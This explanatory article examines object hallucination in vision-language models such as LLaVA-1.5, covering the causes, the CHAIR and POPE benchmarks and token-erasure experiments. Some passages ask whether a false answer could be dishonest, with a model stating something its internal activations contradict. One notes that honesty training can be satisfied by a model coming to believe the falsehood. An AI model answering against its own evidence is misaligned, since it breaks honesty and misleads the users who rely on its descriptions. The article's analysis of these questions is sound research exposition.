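# Object hallucination in vision-language models: perceptual error or dishonest fabrication

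## What it means for a model to describe an object that is not there

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about medical scans and describe surroundings to users who cannot see them. Sometimes a model states that an object is in the image when it is not. Researchers call this object hallucination, and they disagree about what kind of failure it is. The model may have failed to register what the image shows, or it may have registered it well enough and then added something that usually appears in such a scene. Another question is whether a false report like this could ever be called dishonest. That would seem to require that something in the model had registered the truth while its answer contradicted it.

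A post on the forum LessWrong, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, describes giving LLaVA-1.5-7B a photograph of a dog standing on grass and asking, "Is there a lamp in this image?" The model answered "yes", although the photograph contained no lamp. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a small open model from 2023. It is weak by current standards, but much of the research on object hallucination uses it because anyone can download it and inspect its internal states.

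If a model answers "yes" when asked whether an absent object is in an image, the answer is a hallucination because it unambiguously asserts that the object is there. A caption, by contrast, can mention an object without asserting its presence. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) classifies the ways this happens: "a bench for people to sit on" doesn't imply that people are in the picture, someone can be "waiting for the train" when no train is visible, and "possibly a bird" is a hedge.

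### From photograph to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts in a row, a layout that LLaVA made standard, according to *From Pixels to Words* (2026). The first part, the vision encoder, divides the photograph into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. LLaVA-1.5 uses the CLIP encoder, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, and it turns each picture into 576 vectors. These vectors have no labels such as "dog" or "lamp", and the later parts of the model may or may not be able to identify from them what is in the picture.

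A connector then converts each vector into the format that the language model accepts. It is a small network, in the simplest case a single matrix multiplication. The converted vectors are the image tokens. ("Token" otherwise means a word or a piece of a word, which also has a vector of its own inside the model.)

The language model is a text generator of the kind behind chatbots. It receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing the Qwen 2.5 VL models, explains that the vectors for the patches simply take their place in the input alongside the vectors for words. From the language model's side, then, the photograph is a stretch of unusual words next to the question. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) writes the step that produces each new token as

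$$p(o_l \mid o_{<l}, Z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o h_l)$$

*Z* is the joined sequence of image tokens and question, *o* with the subscript "<*l*" stands for the tokens the model has already written, and *h* is the language model's internal vector at the current step. The matrix *W* turns *h* into a score for each of the vocabulary's entries, of which LLaVA-1.5 has 32,000. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, usually a very probable one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step.

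The model writes a long caption in many such steps, and each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The lamp question takes only one step because, as *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, a single token answers a yes/no question about existence. The model answered "yes" because "yes" had a higher score than "no" at that position. The formula has no separate step for checking the picture for a lamp, so any checking has to happen inside the computation of *h*.

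Some newer models leave out the vision encoder and pass lightly processed image patches straight into the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) lists Gemma 4 12B Unified among them. In these models, the same network processes the image and writes the description, which makes it harder to tell whether a hallucinated object came from an error in seeing or in writing.

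### Where the lamp could come in

The vision encoder could represent a lamp because something else in the photograph, say a pale fence post behind the dog, may produce vectors much like those a lamp would produce. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSIM*, show what looks like such a case, in which a model describes a handbag in a picture of a motorcycle, probably because the leather seat resembles one. The encoder could also capture too little detail to distinguish a lamp from other objects. *From Pixels to Words* describes encoders such as CLIP as keeping the general meaning of a picture while discarding texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure.

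The connector could lose detail that the encoder had captured. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) distinguishes a loss of information from a geometric collapse, in which features that were distinct before the connector become entangled after it. A loss removes evidence that would have ruled out a lamp, and a collapse could leave "post" and "lamp" so close together that the language model cannot separate them, but neither adds a lamp by itself.

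Another possible explanation is the language model's learned associations. In Park and Li's example, a model describes a birthday party and includes a dining table, though the picture shows a cake and no table, because cakes and tables often appear together in the training data. This doesn't directly explain the present case, since a dog on grass has no similar association with a lamp, but the model may have a bias towards the word "yes" itself. The LessWrong post notes that models in LLaVA's family are known to lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows.

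The question "Is there a lamp?" could itself suggest a lamp, because it puts the word into the input, where it can influence everything computed afterwards. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, study a stronger form, in which the prompt asks the model to describe four waterlilies when the picture has three. Questions can influence people in the same way. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed students a film of a car accident and asked some of them how fast a car was going when it passed the barn, though the film had no barn. A week later, 17.3 percent of these students said they had seen one, compared with 2.7 percent of those whose question didn't mention one. "Is there a lamp?" doesn't presuppose a lamp, but Loftus found in a further experiment that even plain questions about absent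 objects increased false reports a week later, though by less. The comparison is limited because her witnesses answered from memory, while the model still has the image tokens in its input when it answers.

Finally, the model could answer "yes" even though its internal activations contain a pattern from which a researcher can tell that there is no lamp. The LessWrong post argues that LLaVA's lamp is an example, but such a pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows the lamp is absent.

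These explanations are compatible. *Watch Closely* (2025) names weak perception and reliance on the language model's priors as the two main causes of object hallucination, and describes them as often entangled, since an encoder error can lead the language model into more errors. A coarse encoder may not capture enough detail to show whether an object is present, and the language model's priors may then determine the answer.

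### Perceptual error, language prior and confabulation

A perceptual error is a false report that arises because the model's visual representation is wrong or too poor. A driver makes the same kind of error when he brakes at dusk for a plastic bag that he mistakes for a cat. If asked why he braked, he says there was a cat. His report is false because he misperceived the bag, but it matches what he perceived.

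A language prior is a model's prediction of the next words from text alone. Similarly, a listener who hears "fish and" on a bad telephone line fills in "chips". A model could not write a sentence without such predictions. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) separates questions that can be answered from the text alone from questions that need the image. A language prior works well for the first kind but does harm when it determines the answer to the second, such as whether there is a lamp in a particular photograph.

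Expectations about scenes affect people in much the same way. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists William Brewer and James Treyens had participants wait briefly in an academic's office and then asked them, in another room, what it had contained. Many remembered things that were not there, including books, a telephone and a lamp. Macmillan's *False Memories of a Psychology Professor's Office*, a textbook account of the study, explains that all the false items were ones a typical office would contain. A language model's expectations come from text rather than a lifetime of being in rooms, but a great deal of text describes rooms.

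The participants were not lying. Psychologists would call their answers confabulation, which is a false report that fills a gap with plausible content, without intent to deceive. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a patient whose memory was impaired by damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry knew that he was married with four children, but when asked how long he had been married, he said four months. The true answer was 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he said, falsely, that they were adopted. He believed both answers. Bortolotti does not count people as confabulating if they know that what they report is untrue. She also prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding in evidence rather than its falsity, because a groundless story can happen to be true. Similarly, a model that said "yes" whenever it was asked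 if an image contained a lamp would be right whenever there was one, but its answers would still not be based on the image.

de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, think "confabulation" a better word than "hallucination" for the errors of text-only language models. A hallucination in a person is a false perception, and a text-only model perceives nothing. They find "hallucination" more apt for speech recognition systems, which turn a signal from outside into words and can produce words that nobody spoke. A vision-language model has something of both, an incoming signal and a text generator, so the customary name "object hallucination" should not decide the matter in favour of perception. Nor does calling the lamp a confabulation show that LLaVA has a sincere belief in it, as Henry had in his four months of marriage. De Boer and colleagues place the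 likeness in observable behaviour, the filling of gaps and the pull towards a coherent story, and stress that the mechanisms underneath differ.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement is truthful if it agrees with the world, and honest if it agrees with what the speaker believes. A neighbour who says the bakery is open, because it was open at this hour last week, is honest even if the hours have changed and the statement is false. If the neighbour believes the bakery is open but says it is shut because he wants the last loaf for himself, he is being dishonest, even if it turns out to be shut.

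*Truthful AI* (2021), a long study of how developers and regulators might keep AI systems from stating falsehoods, puts the distinction into logical form and adds a third term. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful. If LLaVA has beliefs about the photograph and falsely answers "yes", it is either deluded, because it believes there is a lamp, or it fails the test of honesty, because it doesn't. Perceptual error and human-style confabulation both count as delusion.

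*Truthful AI* warns that it was unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to the systems of its day, such as the text-only model GPT-3. Applied literally, the second line would count every statement by a system without beliefs as dishonest, yet few people would call a talking thermometer dishonest. A charge of dishonesty therefore needs either an account of what in the model plays the part of belief or a definition that doesn't depend on belief, and writers on the subject have proposed both.

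### Why the answer alone cannot decide

An example from Bortolotti closely matches the case of the lamp. It builds on an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose one of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but explained their choice by qualities such as its softness or colour. Bortolotti imagines three participants who all say, in the same words, that they chose their pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia believes this and chose her pair for that reason, so her explanation is correct even though her belief about the brightness is false. Roberto chose his pair because of its position but doesn't know this, so he is confabulating when he gives brightness as the reason. Swati also chose by position, but she thinks she is being asked for a good reason to choose a pair, and gives one.

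A model's false "yes" to a question about a lamp likewise has several possible causes. The encoder could represent a lamp that is not there, the language model could lean strongly towards agreement, or the model could register the lamp's absence in activations that have too little influence on the final score. A longer answer would not help much, because "a brass lamp stands behind the dog" could come from a misread fence post or from common patterns in captions. Asking the model whether it is sure produces more text by the same procedure, and the example of Henry's adopted children shows that a second answer may reveal little about the first. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to remove the image, rephrase the question, or read the model's internal activations.

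The source of the error matters because different errors need different repairs. A perceptual error calls for better vision. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes retraining the encoder with captions that GPT-4 has altered by inserting absent objects or removing present ones, so that the encoder has to learn the difference between nearly identical descriptions. For the connector, it proposes a training objective that aligns image tokens with the matching text. An error that comes from the language prior calls for better use of an image that the model has already represented well enough, so *NoLan* (2026) suppresses the prior. Improving the encoder does little if the model already registers that the lamp is absent. If the encoder has represented a lamp, suppressing the prior is also little help,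 because the model would then rely more on bad visual evidence.

If the answer were dishonest, developers would need to change what the model tends to say, given what it has registered. They might train it to answer in line with its own internal evidence, or to say that it cannot tell. But *Truthful AI* points out that a system can meet a demand for honesty alone by coming to believe the falsehood. In the case of the dog on the grass, the model would still answer "yes", but it would no longer have the internal sign that there was no lamp.

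## How CHAIR and POPE count hallucinated objects

Researchers mostly use two tests to measure how often a model makes errors like LLaVA's false answer about the lamp. CHAIR checks the objects that a model mentions in its captions, and POPE asks the model yes/no questions about particular objects. Both originally used COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined and labelled objects from 80 categories, such as person, dog, bench and dining table.

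### CHAIR

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) because the usual caption scores could reward an invented object. Those scores measured how closely a caption resembled ones written by people. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one system wrote that she was sitting on a bench, although there was no bench, and another mentioned only the woman and the phone. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a popular measure of this kind, while the correct one scored 0.54.

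To compute CHAIR, a program splits each caption into words and makes plurals singular. It then looks the words up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. Compounds need special handling so that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The program ignores any word that matches none of the 80 categories. It also ignores how the caption uses a word, so "a bench for people to sit on" counts as mentioning a person.

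The program then needs a list of what is in the photograph. It combines the labels on the annotators' outlines with the objects that people mentioned in their own captions of the same picture. Rohrbach and colleagues found that leaving out either source raised the measured rate of hallucination, because the program marked correct mentions as false. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, although people call all of these "table", so a correct mention of a coffee table would count as an error if the program used the outlines alone. Captions alone would also miss objects, since people leave out much of what a photograph shows.

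There are two scores, one for object instances (i) and one for sentences (s):

$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model writes these captions for three photographs:

| Caption | Objects counted | Absent from the photograph |
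|---|---|---|
| "A dog lies on the grass beside a lamp." | dog | none counted |
| "A kitchen with an oven, a sink and a vase on the table." | oven, sink, vase, dining table | vase |
| "A player on a bench eats a hot dog next to a bottle and a cup." | person, bench, hot dog, bottle, cup | bottle, cup |

Three of the ten object mentions are false, so CHAIR-i is 30 percent. Two of the three captions contain a false mention, so CHAIR-s is 67 percent. The last caption has two invented objects and the kitchen caption has one, but the two captions count equally towards CHAIR-s. The lamp affects neither score, even if the first photograph has no lamp, because COCO has no lamp category.

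Some later papers compute the scores differently. *CausalLens* describes CHAIR-i as the average of each caption's own ratio and checks mentions only against the outlines. Averaging the ratios in the example (0, 25 and 40 percent) gives 22 percent instead of 30.

The systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested in 2018 were much smaller than today's vision-language models and wrote sentences of about nine words. On the standard COCO test set, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of their captions contained a hallucinated object (CHAIR-s), and CHAIR-i ranged from 5.4 to 12.9 percent. Neural Baby Talk, which built its sentences around the output of an object detector, had the lowest rates. Training a system to maximise CIDEr often made it hallucinate more. TopDown's CHAIR-s, for example, rose from 8.4 to 13.6 percent after such training, although its CIDEr score improved.

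Furniture accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the hallucinated objects, and the dining table was the most common one for nearly every system. Hallucinated objects also tended to appear late in the sentence, at the sixth word on average. Rohrbach and colleagues then compared the errors with the predictions of a model given only the preceding words, which provides evidence about the role of language priors.

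### POPE

Five years later, Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran CHAIR on five early vision-language models and found that the scores depended heavily on the wording of the request. They asked each model to "generate a short caption of the image" and, separately, to "provide a brief description of the given image". With the second wording, CHAIR-s rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent for the original LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, and from 25.4 to 76.8 percent for mPLUG-Owl. The ranking also changed, with LLaVA's CHAIR-i slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's under the first wording (10.5 against 11.1 percent) but slightly higher under the second (18.8 against 18.2 percent).

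Much of the change came with longer captions. mPLUG-Owl's captions nearly tripled in average length, while InstructBLIP's were very short in both cases and its CHAIR-s stayed between 3 and 4 percent. CHAIR-s rises partly because a caption with more object mentions has more chances to contain an error. If one mention in ten is false and the errors are independent, a caption with three mentions has a 27 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9³), and a caption with eight has a 57 percent chance. This can't explain why CHAIR-i also rose, which means that a larger share of the mentions in the longer captions were false.

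Li and colleagues concluded that CHAIR was unstable, and they worried that its hand-written matching rules would produce errors on the freer prose of the new models. Their alternative, Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE), replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" They chose 500 COCO photographs, each with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each photograph. Three questions are about objects in the picture and three are about objects that are not, so "yes" is correct exactly half the time.

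POPE comes in three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects. Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse. The random version picks absent objects by chance, perhaps a giraffe or a surfboard. The popular version picks the most frequent objects in the whole dataset that are missing from this picture, such as a person or a car. The adversarial version picks absent objects that most often appear with the ones in the picture, which would probably include a mouse. Li and colleagues designed the last two versions after finding that roughly half of the objects models hallucinated in captions were among COCO's ten most common, and that models also often hallucinated objects that usually appear with the ones in the picture.

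Suppose a model answers 100 such questions, 50 about present objects and 50 about absent ones:

| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 45 | 15 |
| Model answers "no" | 5 | 35 |

POPE turns these counts into five numbers:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (45 + 35) / 100 = 80 percent.
- Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right: 45 / 60 = 75 percent.
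- Recall is the share of present objects to which the model answers "yes": 45 / 50 = 90 percent.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 82 percent.
- The yes-rate is the share of all questions that the model answers with "yes": 60 / 100 = 60 percent.

Only the 15 false "yes" answers are hallucinations. In each of the 5 false "no" answers, the model missed an object, which lowers accuracy as much as a hallucination does. A model that answered "yes" to everything would have an accuracy of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 66.7 percent, so a model can get an F1 in the high sixties without using the picture.

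Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested behaved almost exactly like that. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial | F1, adversarial | Yes-rate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 | 50.7 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 66.6 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
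| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 74.4 | 78.5 | 69.0 |

The adversarial questions were much harder for the two models that distinguished present objects from absent ones. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for about 93 percent of the present objects in both the random and adversarial versions. Its accuracy fell in the adversarial version because it answered "yes" for about 45 percent of the absent objects, compared with about 16 percent in the random version.

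To show that POPE was more stable than CHAIR, Li and colleagues tried four wordings of each test on LLaVA. CHAIR-i varied between 10.5 and 18.8 percent, while POPE's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. This is weaker evidence than it looks because LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question, which gives an F1 close to 66.7 however the question is worded. MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP would have been better for the comparison.

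They did use these two models to check whether yes/no answers agree with captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. So for these models, at least, the two tests mostly detected the same behaviour.

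*Mask What Matters* (2026) describes an expanded version of POPE with 27,000 questions, which adds images from A-OKVQA and GQA. For the COCO questions, the paper uses later labels that correct errors in the original annotations.

### What current models score

Researchers now usually run CHAIR on 500 COCO photographs with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." and let the model write up to 512 tokens. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) gives results on both tests for several open models of similar size. Those below are for the unmodified models, before the paper's own method for reducing hallucination. Apart from caption length, the figures are percentages:

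| Model | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Average caption length | POPE accuracy | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.6 | 13.5 | 83 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.6 | 7.1 | 144 | 83.3 | 80.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 21.2 | 7.1 | 100 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 26.2 | 6.4 | 146 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.6 | 9.8 | 317 | 89.2 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.1 | 10.6 | 326 | 89.8 | 89.5 |

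Qwen3.5-9B, from early 2026, has the best POPE accuracy in the table but the worst CHAIR-s, worse even than LLaVA-1.5 from 2023. Its captions are about four times as long as LLaVA-1.5's, giving it far more chances to include at least one false object. Its CHAIR-i is lower, meaning that a smaller share of the objects it mentions are false. Length also affects the scores of a single model. In *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026), raising the limit from 32 to 64 tokens increased CHAIR-s from 16.4 to 30.4 percent and CHAIR-i from 6.5 to 10.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL with VAF, a method for reducing hallucinations.

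A model can also lower its CHAIR scores by mentioning fewer objects. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026) therefore reports an F1 score for captions, which falls if a model leaves out objects in the picture. In its tests, the PAI method reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 52.6 to 42.4 percent, but F1 fell from 80.7 to 75.6. The two CHAIR scores can move in opposite directions when a model repeats itself. When Jeong and colleagues removed the limit on how strongly their own method could suppress a word, CHAIR-s fell to 39.2 percent, but the model began to repeat itself and CHAIR-i rose to 29.7.

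The same model can get different scores in different papers. For the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Jeong and colleagues report a CHAIR-s of 31.6 percent, seven points above the figure in the table. The two papers used different random samples of photographs, which may explain some of the gap. A small difference between models in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one hallucinates less than the other.

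POPE accuracy combines two kinds of error, answering "yes" for absent objects and "no" for present ones. Because half the questions concern present objects, we can estimate the rate of each error from accuracy and F1. From the figures in the table, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" for about 20 percent of the absent objects and Qwen2.5-VL for only about 1 percent. LLaVA-1.5 still has the higher accuracy because Qwen2.5-VL missed about a third of the present objects, so accuracy ranks the two models in the wrong order for hallucination.

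Even this breakdown depends on how researchers run the test. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports similar accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its F1 scores imply that the model answered "yes" for 13 to 15 percent of absent objects. The model was also no less accurate on the adversarial questions (82.3 percent) than on the random ones (81.4 percent). In 2023, the adversarial version had lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy by 14 points.

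Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report higher scores in *Seeing without Looking*, with seven open models answering between 94 and 98 percent of POPE questions correctly. Their sample of only 300 questions was probably easier than the full test, since even LLaVA-1.5 reached 94 percent on it, almost ten points above its score in the table.

Models still make more errors on harder tests of the same kind. The *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can tell if objects exist across several images at once. On these questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large commercial models from 2025, averaged 78.4 and 75.4 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 65.4 percent.

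## The view that the model misperceives the image

On this view, the error lies in the encoder or the connector, and the language model correctly describes what the image tokens contain. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) gives the basic argument that the encoder's features set an upper limit on the visual content available to later components. If two different photographs produce the same vectors, no language model can tell them apart. Poor vision can therefore cause hallucinations, but experiments are needed to determine whether it usually does.

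### Photographs that CLIP cannot tell apart

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for photographs of this kind. CLIP can summarise a whole picture as one vector, and the cosine similarity of two such vectors is close to 1 if they point in nearly the same direction. The researchers compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone and keeps more visual detail. They looked for pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

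They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would score about 25 percent. People answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 scored below 25 percent, and even GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored more than 50 points below people. Scores below chance fit the perceptual explanation well, because a model that can't tell two pictures apart will tend to give the same answer for both, get only one right and receive no credit for the pair.

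The questions fell into nine kinds, and LLaVA-1.5 tended to do badly on the same kinds as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. A correlation across only nine points is weak evidence, and some kinds of question may be hard for any system. Tong and colleagues ran a better test by changing the visual input. They trained versions of LLaVA on a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 features, and these models answered more of the questions correctly, although too large a share of DINOv2 features made them worse at following instructions.

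Most of these questions are about details of objects that are in the picture, such as their number or orientation. The questions closest to object hallucination are about whether specific features are present. On those, the version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 matched only 20 percent of the pairs to the right descriptions, and the best of ten encoders matched 26.7 percent. But the pairs were designed to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often CLIP fails on ordinary photographs. Further training can also partly correct the weakness, as *un²CLIP* (2025) showed by improving several CLIP models on such pairs.

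### Hallucination in CLIP without a language model

*Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP directly on absent objects. CLIP has a text encoder as well as a vision encoder, so it can score how well a caption fits a picture. Each of 1,500 photographs came with one correct caption and 27 false ones. GPT-4 wrote most of the false captions by inserting one to three absent objects into the correct caption, and the rest by removing or altering something in it.

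The correct caption should get the highest score. With CLIP ViT-L/14, a common choice for vision-language models, it did so for 19.0 percent of the photographs, compared with 3.6 percent for random guessing. The best model in the CLIP family reached 39.6 percent. CLIP doesn't write text, so the influence of a half-written caption can't explain these errors. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to CLIP's training, which involved matching a picture to its caption among captions of other pictures. A system can learn to tell "a dog on the grass" from "a kitchen with an oven" without learning to detect that someone has added a lamp to the dog's caption.

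Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, dispute this reading. They left CLIP unchanged and altered only the scoring, averaging the score of the whole caption with the scores of its individual nouns. Accuracy on the COCO photographs rose from 22.6 to 62.2 percent. An invented chair may barely lower the score of a long, otherwise correct caption, but the word "chair" alone fits the picture badly. CLIP's image vector must therefore have contained much of the information that the original test missed. Some of the fault probably lies in CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use.

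Replacing LLaVA's encoder with a better one is a more informative test. Liu and colleagues retrained CLIP on captions with inserted and removed objects, then retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the new encoder. Their precision and recall figures for POPE's COCO questions imply that the model's rate of answering "yes" about absent objects fell from about 20 to about 9 percent. The model also missed more objects that were present, with recall falling from 91.9 to 85.1 percent. Its captions hardly improved, with CHAIR-s falling from 56.4 to 55.0 percent. So the encoder seems to matter a good deal for yes/no questions but much less for long descriptions, where the model's own text has more influence.

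Oh and Hwang cite this experiment as evidence against the perceptual view, because Liu and colleagues report that POPE accuracy fell from 85.4 to 81.2 percent. The second figure is probably a misprint. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so the precision and recall in the same column give an accuracy of about 88 percent.

### Testing LLaVA's parts one at a time

Jing and colleagues tried to find the faulty part of LLaVA by testing each one separately. For the language model, they replaced the photograph with a written list of the objects in it and asked the POPE questions as usual. For CLIP, they compared how well it matched the picture to "There is a dog in the image" and to the same sentence with an absent object. These are the accuracies for the 7B model, in percent:

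| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with the photograph | 87.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| LLaVA's language model with a list of objects | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| CLIP alone | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.0 |

The adversarial column is the most informative. If the language model's associations were strong enough to make it report a mouse on any desk with a keyboard, they should have lowered the scores here even with a written list, but they had almost no effect. Jing and colleagues conclude that most of the problem comes from the encoder or the connector.

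They then tested whether the connector lost information by training simple classifiers on the vectors before and after it. For the 13B model, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 72.0 to 70.8 percent, so the connector preserved nearly everything the classifiers could use. But the converted vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions to those of a matching caption, with cosine similarities between 0.03 and 0.06. The connector may therefore keep the information in a form that the language model can't easily use.

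The test with written lists is less decisive than it looks. To answer "Is there a mouse?" from a list, the model only has to check whether the word "mouse" occurs in it. An image gives it hundreds of vectors with evidence of varying strength, and associations can influence the answer more where that evidence is weak. The result shows that the language model doesn't override clear written evidence, but not whether it overrides clear visual evidence. *NoLan*, which also tested the encoder, attributes the hallucinations to language priors. The result also doesn't extend to other kinds of hallucination. When Jing and colleagues asked the 7B model about relations between objects, such as whether a dog was standing on a table, it was less accurate with a written description than with the photograph (63.2 against 67.6 percent).

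Fixes based on this view also had small effects, so if vision is the main cause, they did little to correct it. A version of CLIP retrained to notice inserted and missing objects raised LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial questions from 85.1 to 85.9 percent. Aligning the connector better raised accuracy on the random questions from 87.4 to 88.6 percent but slightly lowered it on the adversarial ones.

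### Erasing the image tokens behind a hallucinated object

*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct evidence for the perceptual view. The paper examines which parts of the image a model uses when it names an absent object, and what happens if those parts are removed.

Their tool is attention. At each layer of the language model, the vector for a new word draws on the vectors before it, and a set of weights fixes how much it takes from each. To find the layer where these weights best show which object a word refers to, Che and colleagues used 500 COCO photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around the objects. For each object word *i*, they computed the share of its attention to the image that fell inside the right box:

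$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{box}} a_{ik}}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_{ij}}$$

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight from word *i* to image token *j*. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share was highest at layer 15 of 32. In most other layers, attention was concentrated on a few image tokens regardless of the word.

Given a photograph of a fruit stand with bananas, kiwis and papayas, LLaVA-1.5 described bananas, apples and oranges. Che and colleagues took the 14 image tokens that received the most attention from the words for the two absent fruits and replaced them with vectors of zeros. In the new caption, the model no longer mentioned apples or oranges, and it included the kiwis it had missed before. Replacing only three of the 14 tokens was enough. These three came from the lower part of the papayas, and the logit lens, a method that converts an internal vector into scores over the vocabulary,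 gave "apple" and "orange" among their top words.

A language prior alone does not easily explain this. Both captions open by describing a fruit stand at a grocery store, and those words should suggest apples equally strongly each time. Only the image tokens differed. This suggests that the papaya's skin produced vectors much like those of an apple, and that the false object was therefore already in the language model's input before it generated any text.

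Che and colleagues repeated the test on 200 COCO photographs that reliably made LLaVA-1.5 hallucinate. Erasing the five most attended tokens for each hallucinated object removed 74 percent of these objects from the new captions. Erasing eight tokens removed about 80 percent, while the same treatment removed only about 10 percent of real objects.

Their method, EAZY, uses this difference to correct captions automatically:

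1. The model writes a caption, and a program picks out the object words.
2. The program erases the most attended image tokens for all of these words, and the model writes a second caption.
3. Any object missing from the second caption counts as hallucinated.
4. The program restores the other tokens, leaves out only those behind the hallucinated objects, and has the model write the final caption.

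On average, EAZY erases nine of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens. CHAIR-s fell from 49.6 to 38.8 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 55.8 to 26.6 percent for Shikra, another open model. On POPE, accuracy was 85.0 percent, slightly above the 84.7 percent for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with beam search, which compares several possible continuations. The erasure test correctly classified 78.8 percent of the objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions as real or hallucinated, compared with 62.6 percent for the better of two earlier methods.

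### What an erased token may have carried

This inference can fail because a token can support a hallucination without containing a false object. In another of Che and colleagues' photographs, LLaVA-1.5 described a baseball glove that wasn't there, and the word's attention was entirely on a baseball. A baseball doesn't look much like a glove, but the two often appear together. The encoder may have represented the ball correctly, and the language model may then have added the glove because of that association. Erasing the ball would remove the glove from the description whether the error came from the encoder or the language model, because it would remove both the cue and any false percept.

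The fruit stand is a better example for the perceptual view, and so is a photograph in which LLaVA-1.5 described a television while attending to a glass-fronted microwave. Even in these cases, the scene could have contributed to the error. Fruit stands usually have apples, and the model might identify a vague reddish patch as an apple only because it is at a fruit stand.

The survival of real objects doesn't show whether the model misread the hallucinated ones or inferred them from other objects. A large object covers many patches, so a model can lose eight of them and still have plenty of evidence for it. The real objects that did disappear tended to be small or at the edge of the picture. EAZY may therefore detect objects with thin visual support, which would include both a misread papaya and a glove inferred from a ball.

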